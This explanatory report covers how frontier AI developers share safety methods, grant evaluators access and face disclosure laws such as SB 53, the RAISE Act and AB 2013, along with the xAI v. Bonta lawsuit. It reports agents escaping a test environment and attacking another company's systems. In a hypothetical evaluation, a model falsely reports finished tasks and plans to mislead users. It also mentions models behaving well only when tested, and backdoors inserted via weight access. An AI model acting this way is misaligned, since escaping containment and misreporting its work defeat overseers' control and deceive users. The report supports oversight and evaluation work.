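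Real developers probably fall between these two cases. Shortages of chips and electricity limit performance, but safety problems sometimes hold a developer back first. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI paused some training after its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face's systems. A better way to contain agents would have let OpenAI resume sooner. The model also leaves out the possibility that a safety method raises the performance limit itself, as reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably did.

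*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies face a common risk of disaster. They can race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, so sharing a method that reduces the risk might prolong the race. The companies also find it harder to agree on a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden. This is a reason to share information about what models can do as well as methods for making them safe. Forum members share such information about dangerous capabilities.

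The effect of sharing is less clear when it helps a weaker competitor catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race, and those who fell behind tended towards unsafe development. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding comes from exploratory analysis, and a player in a game has far less at stake than a company. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach nearly the opposite result for states that are only moderately hostile to each other. In their model, the weaker side uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

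Both results support sharing methods that improve safety without improving performance. Such a method makes the weaker competitor's system less dangerous without helping that competitor catch up in performance. However, methods that meet this condition are hard to find.

A leader could also share technology in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, takes this idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. In its model, the leader shares some of its discoveries, and the weaker side agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The model covers technical discoveries in general and does not include spending on safety.

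Regular cash payments would not work as well, because the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the weaker side to threaten to race. The weaker side would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the weaker side close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. When winning is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The nuclear comparison also suggests a risk, since some critics believe that civilian assistance helped spread weapons technology.

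### What rival states could share

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

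They look for AI safety topics with the same advantage. Cooperation could make AI more dangerous everywhere, help a rival more than it helps one's own side, reveal secrets about other technology, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage. They then assess four areas.

| Area | Example | Main risk | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's chips and security | Good |
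| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country could shape the standard to suit its own companies | Good |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing centre for safety research | A rival could use it to develop dangerous systems | Harder |
| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack | The tests could reveal sensitive knowledge or ways to get more out of a model | Harder |

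Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it confirms a claim that one side has already made, so it need not reveal much new information. However, a rival might hide a flaw in a verification tool and use it to cheat later, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Protocols also suit cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know.

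Some topics within the harder areas are fairly safe to share. Software for running tests reveals less than the tests themselves, and a test for biased answers reveals less than one for cyberattacks. Bucknall and colleagues do not separately assess techniques for training a model to behave well. These may be the methods a rival would most like to have, and they can also improve capabilities, as the paper's example of human feedback shows.

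### Adoption by Chinese developers

Chinese developers can use anything American developers publish, and they have adopted at least the general techniques. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a late stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of models that check prompts and answers for unsafe content, a similar idea to OpenAI's safeguard models. Alibaba released the weights openly, so developers outside China can use these models too.

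In 2024, seventeen Chinese companies also signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a Chinese government think tank, as Bucknall and colleagues note. On AI safety papers published since 2017, American researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, though most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

A company's safety promises and published papers are poor evidence of what it does before it releases a model. The Transformer opinion piece *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* says that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones, but gives no evidence. To check this, someone would need to run the same tests on comparable models from both countries and see what each developer did with the results.

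Adopting safety methods may also matter less for open-weight models, which many Chinese developers release, because users can easily remove the safeguards. Methods that keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights would help most.

### Why developers withhold safety methods

Anthropic waived a fairly strong copyright in its constitution, and OpenAI chose a licence for its safeguard models that includes permission to use any patents it holds in them. Both companies seem to have expected to gain more from wide use than from fees. These published examples suggest that weak legal protection is not the main reason for secrecy. If it were, developers would charge for what the law protects well and give away less of what it protects poorly.

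Other motives explain most of what stays private. Forum members exchange jailbreaks in confidence because publishing them would help attackers, and no change in intellectual property law would remove that danger. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo gives it a head start, which companies in many industries prefer to patents as protection. Its alleged refusal to publish unflattering comparisons is meant to protect its reputation.

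The law probably affects confidential sharing more than publication, because the owner of a trade secret may be unable to prove that a competitor misused it, as xAI found. Stronger trade secret law would reduce this risk and might lead members to exchange training methods as well as warnings. It would do little to encourage publication, because a published method is no longer a trade secret.

The argument that law limits what developers share about safety is strongest for raw reasoning traces. Safety researchers could read these traces for signs that a model is planning to deceive its users, but other developers could use them to train their own models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI withholds the traces from both groups. It might show more if courts reliably enforced bans on distillation, but it would still have reason to be cautious about distillers beyond the reach of American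 courts.

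## Access for outside testers and disclosure required by law

A developer worried about distillation can still show raw reasoning traces to an outside tester who agrees to keep them confidential. Developers' trade secrets are at greater risk when a government orders them to publish information about their models.

### What testers can establish

Hurel and colleagues, who drew on 39 experts for a project that Google supported, describe four common kinds of test. Testers may measure a model's dangerous capabilities (such as automating a cyberattack), check whether it tends to deceive or sabotage, try to break its safeguards, or measure how much it would help a real person cause harm.

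A tester with black-box access, who sees only outputs, can prove that a model will do something dangerous by getting it to do so once. Showing that the model almost never behaves this way takes far more queries. If a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 1,000, a tester who runs 100 conversations has a 9.5% chance of seeing it. With 3,000 conversations, the chance rises to 95%. Thousands of automated queries also look a lot like distillation, so the developer may have to exempt the tester from its usual limits. Black-box testers can also misjudge why a model answered as it did, because they don't know how the developer built it.

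Grey-box access can include the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. If a model refused a dangerous request but assigned a 5% probability to a first word that signals agreement, the tester learns from that one response that about one attempt in 20 would start that way. Grey-box testers may also read the model's raw reasoning, which could show that it behaved well only because it recognised a test. Some can fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

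With white-box access, a tester can record activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, and look for patterns that accompany deception. Testers can also use the developer's internal documents to check whether it published its own test results selectively. Hurel and colleagues think white-box access probably gives the most accurate assessment of risk.

### What each kind of access exposes

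Hurel and colleagues also produced an Access–Risk Matrix, which rates how much each kind of access would help someone who misused it. The table below shows part of the matrix.

| What the tester can do | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of the methods | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Read weights and activations | High | Medium | Medium | High |
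| Change the weights | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| See training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| See test results and threat models | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that kind of access. The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, are based on expert opinion, research and public incidents. Little of the evidence comes from actual evaluations because developers rarely disclose security failures.

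Training data gets a high rating for reconstruction because it can reveal how the developer collected, filtered and ordered its material. The rating for queries is harder to use because it covers both final answers and raw reasoning traces. The traces are more useful for distillation, so a developer should probably treat a request for them as riskier than the table indicates.

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's weights the most dangerous kind of access overall. Someone with it could remove the safeguards or insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. A developer can reduce this danger by letting the tester alter a separate copy that no customer uses, though a copy without safeguards would be especially useful to a thief.

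### Testing without giving away the secret

The simplest protection is a confidentiality agreement, but it does little good after a leak. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could have let the researchers inspect the model on machines the company controlled, which would have made copying harder.

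Hurel and colleagues recommend combining contracts with technical limits. A developer can provide an environment that blocks exports, record each session, and make accounts expire automatically. The contract can require the tester to destroy data afterwards and forbid saving outputs for distillation. But recording sessions shows the developer which questions the tester asks, and the developer could then train its model to do well on them.

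In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the testing team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose having an AI system summarise or analyse documents that are too sensitive to share. The tester would then have to trust the system's summary, and would still need a way to check that the developer had supplied all the relevant documents.

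In a hypothetical case, an evaluator called Heron wants to know whether an unreleased model from a developer called Alder misleads its users. Heron asks for hosted access and the model's raw reasoning, but not for the weights, which it doesn't need to answer the question.

Alder decides that the main risks are distillation and stolen passwords. It gives accounts to two named analysts for six weeks and requires them to log in with a physical security key. The contract bars Heron from training a model on anything it sees and requires it to report a dangerous capability to Alder within 24 hours. Alder gets 21 days to check the draft report for errors and confidential information, but it cannot veto the conclusions.

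Heron begins with black-box tests on 400 simulated office tasks. In four of them, the model falsely reports that it has finished. The analysts then go to a secure room at Alder, where they can read but not copy the reasoning behind all 400 answers. They find eight more cases in which the model planned to mislead the user, although the answer showed no sign of this. The deeper access therefore raises the measured rate from 1% to 3%.

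After reading the draft, Alder asks Heron to remove the quotations from the reasoning, the prompts that triggered the deception, and the 3% figure. Heron paraphrases the quotations and holds back the prompts until Alder has fixed the problem. It keeps the figure, because readers would learn almost nothing from the report without it. In the published report, Heron also states how many tasks it ran, what it could see and what kinds of information it left out. Alder's board receives the full version.

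Real testers are often in a weaker position than Heron. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. They also say developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the tests. If Alder had been able to block the report, the public could not have told a bad result from a test that never took place. A contract could partly solve this problem by letting the evaluator announce every test it begins.

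### From testing models to auditing companies

A test of a well-behaved public model can miss dangers elsewhere in the company, such as poor security around its weights or a more dangerous model that only staff use. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose frontier AI auditing, in which outside experts use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices as a whole.

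One auditing proposal defines four levels of assurance, depending on how much the auditor has to take on trust. It recommends the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers. It calls for the leading developers to soon reach the second, which requires more confidential information and a broader look at the company. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

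An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and to expire when those conditions change. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, with automated monitoring of the model. But continuous monitoring would give the auditor a permanent connection to the developer's systems, and Hurel and colleagues rate long-lasting access to computing infrastructure as a high risk.

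The proposal relies on private auditors, partly because governments may lack the necessary expertise, staff and speed. Among existing private evaluators, Apollo Research looks for models that secretly pursue their own goals, METR measures how well models carry out substantial tasks, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for income or future access has a reason to avoid offending it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a job in the industry.

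A waiting period would also protect trade secrets, since an auditor who had studied one developer's training methods could not immediately join another developer. The waiting period might be hard to enforce in California, which has a rule against barring people from joining a competitor.

Government institutes don't need the developers' fees, and they can draw on official knowledge about weapons that a private company may not be allowed to see. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. But governments can change an institute's priorities. In 2025 the American centre shifted its focus to national security, including flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. A developer may also hesitate to show its secrets to a foreign government's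 institute.

A government institute is better placed than a private auditor to test whether a model could help build a weapon. Private auditors could complement this work by examining a company's routine security and checking that it follows its own rules. Neither can do much if the developer refuses access and no law requires the developer to grant it.

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. The companies must choose their auditors a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. How much the audits achieve will depend on what the auditors are allowed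 to see and publish.

### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require some disclosure, but all three protect trade secrets. A separate California law on training data, AB 2013, has no trade secret exception.

| Law | What the developer publishes | What it gives the authorities | Treatment of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | The developer may redact them |
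| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Safety incidents within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use | The developer may redact them |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of the training content | Technical documents on request; serious incidents involving the most capable models | Officials must keep them confidential |
| California AB 2013 | A summary of the training data on 12 topics | Nothing further | No exception |

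Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, only large developers must publish a safety framework. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the framework explains how the developer deals with catastrophic risks and cybersecurity, and the developer must publish any major change within 30 days.

The RAISE Act, which New York amended to resemble the California law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. They must also disclose in their public reports how far outside evaluators took part in assessing risk, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the public will learn when a developer has relied entirely on its own tests.

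A New York developer may redact what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the developer must describe and justify each redaction where possible, and keep the original text for five years. SB 53 has essentially the same rule.

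A developer decides for itself what to redact, at least at first. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general see the full safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge. Investigators who suspect abuse can demand the stored, unredacted originals, but a developer that conceals a weakness well may never arouse suspicion.

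The authorities also have to keep some information secret. Under the RAISE Act, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the public cannot use a records request to obtain reports that the office passes to other agencies. The office may also consider the risk to trade secrets before passing a report on. Companies are probably more willing to report incidents frankly if their competitors cannot read the details.

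Officials can demand more in the EU, where the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself and to request access to it, including its source code. Companies that sign the Commission's Code of Practice also commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to internal components and versions without safeguards. Hurel and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the appropriate level of access, which leaves developers and evaluators to argue about it.

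Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can examine evidence that a developer would redact from a public report, so audits are less likely than public reports to force a choice between oversight and secrecy.

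### The Monsanto precedent

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had submitted health and safety data on its pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency. Federal law allowed the agency to disclose some of the data to the public and to use it when assessing competitors' products.

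The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency broke that guarantee. From 1978, the law stated how the agency might use the data, and Monsanto had no claim because it knew this when it applied to sell its products. It also had no claim for data it submitted before 1972, because the government had not promised confidentiality and companies in a heavily regulated industry could expect some disclosure.

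A legislature therefore has more freedom to require disclosure from AI companies if it acts before they come to rely on secrecy. A developer that trains a model today knows that California requires a summary of the training data. A government that promised confidentiality to encourage reporting and later published the reports would be in a much weaker position.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The law requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. They must name the sources or owners of their datasets, say roughly how much data they contain, and state whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, among other things. The law covers models released since January 2022.

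xAI claims that the law takes its trade secrets in two ways. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains the difference. In a "per se" taking, the government appropriates property outright, as when it builds a road across someone's land. Hattingh knows of no company that has won such a claim over a trade secret. In a regulatory taking, a rule damages the property's value so much that the owner deserves compensation. Courts weigh the economic harm, the purpose of the rule, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep its secret.

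Hattingh doubts that a general summary would reveal much. For example, if xAI has invented a better way to filter data, it can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. xAI also argues that it had no warning of the law when it began operating in 2023. But California had never promised to keep such information confidential, so xAI's position looks more like Monsanto's before 1972 than between 1972 and 1978. xAI's best reply is that pesticide companies were already heavily regulated in 1972, whereas AI companies faced very little regulation in 2023.

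On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continues. xAI had to show that it would probably win, but it had not identified its alleged secrets precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI argued that differences between companies' datasets matter for competition, but did not allege that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. xAI may still be able to prove its claim, since courts can let a company describe its secrets in sealed documents.

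xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. This claim largely depends on which of three tests the courts apply:

| Test | What California must show | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and fits it tightly | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Applied by Judge Bernal |
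| The *Zauderer* test for factual commercial statements | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | California's supporters |

Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. He rejected xAI's argument that no consumer could use them, but said he needed more evidence on whether the law required more than necessary. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but that this was not enough for an injunction (quoted in MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). He also found too little evidence to decide xAI's third claim, that terms such as "dataset" are unconstitutionally vague.

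xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime, and the proceedings before Bernal are on hold. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so even a defeat would not end xAI's case.

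The speech claim could affect far more laws than the trade secret claim. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies redact trade secrets, so it is difficult to argue that the laws take them, but redaction does not answer an objection to compelled speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling in favour of strict scrutiny could endanger both laws and Illinois's SB 315. Opponents of the lawsuit quoted in the article think xAI will probably lose. Hattingh adds that the safety laws have a stronger justification than AB 2013 because they aim to prevent mass deaths and billion-dollar damage.

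### Whether secrecy hides weak safety work

Companies have often called disclosure rules a threat to their business. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares xAI with food manufacturers that resisted nutrition labels and with General Motors, which spied on the car-safety campaigner Ralph Nader. The comparison shows that companies sometimes exaggerate how much openness would hurt them, but not that xAI is doing so. Rashkovich is a lawyer for one of the groups supporting California in the case.

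In MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), researchers warn that keeping training data secret can conceal benchmark contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a quarter of a test and can answer 60% of the other questions. It will score 70%, and the developer can advertise an ability the model lacks. If the test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, contamination could make the model look safer than it is.

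The CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing material about biological or chemical weapons from training data is probably the best safeguard against the misuse of models for such weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done this unless it discloses something about its data. The summaries that AB 2013 requires may be too general to show this. OpenAI's summary, for example, groups its data into broad categories such as public material, partnerships and users. A complete list of the removed papers would be specific enough, but it would also help an attacker find them.

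xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. This is plausible, because a rival that learns about a valuable source may be able to license it too. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries without trying to stop the law. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), which supports California, notes that xAI has complied as well, with no apparent harm to its business. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because xAI published only a brief summary and says that the law may require more.

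The risk of helping attackers depends on what a developer publishes. An attacker gains little from knowing that a model failed 3% of its safety tests, but more from seeing the prompts that caused the failures. Hurel and colleagues also warn that a developer's threat models, which describe the attacks it expects, could help an attacker choose a target.

A developer can usually publish how often its safeguards fail without revealing how to defeat them, so it has the weakest case for secrecy when it withholds test results. It has a stronger case for keeping prompts, filtering methods and raw reasoning secret. An auditor or regulator can examine these in confidence, as long as someone other than the developer decides whether any redactions were necessary.
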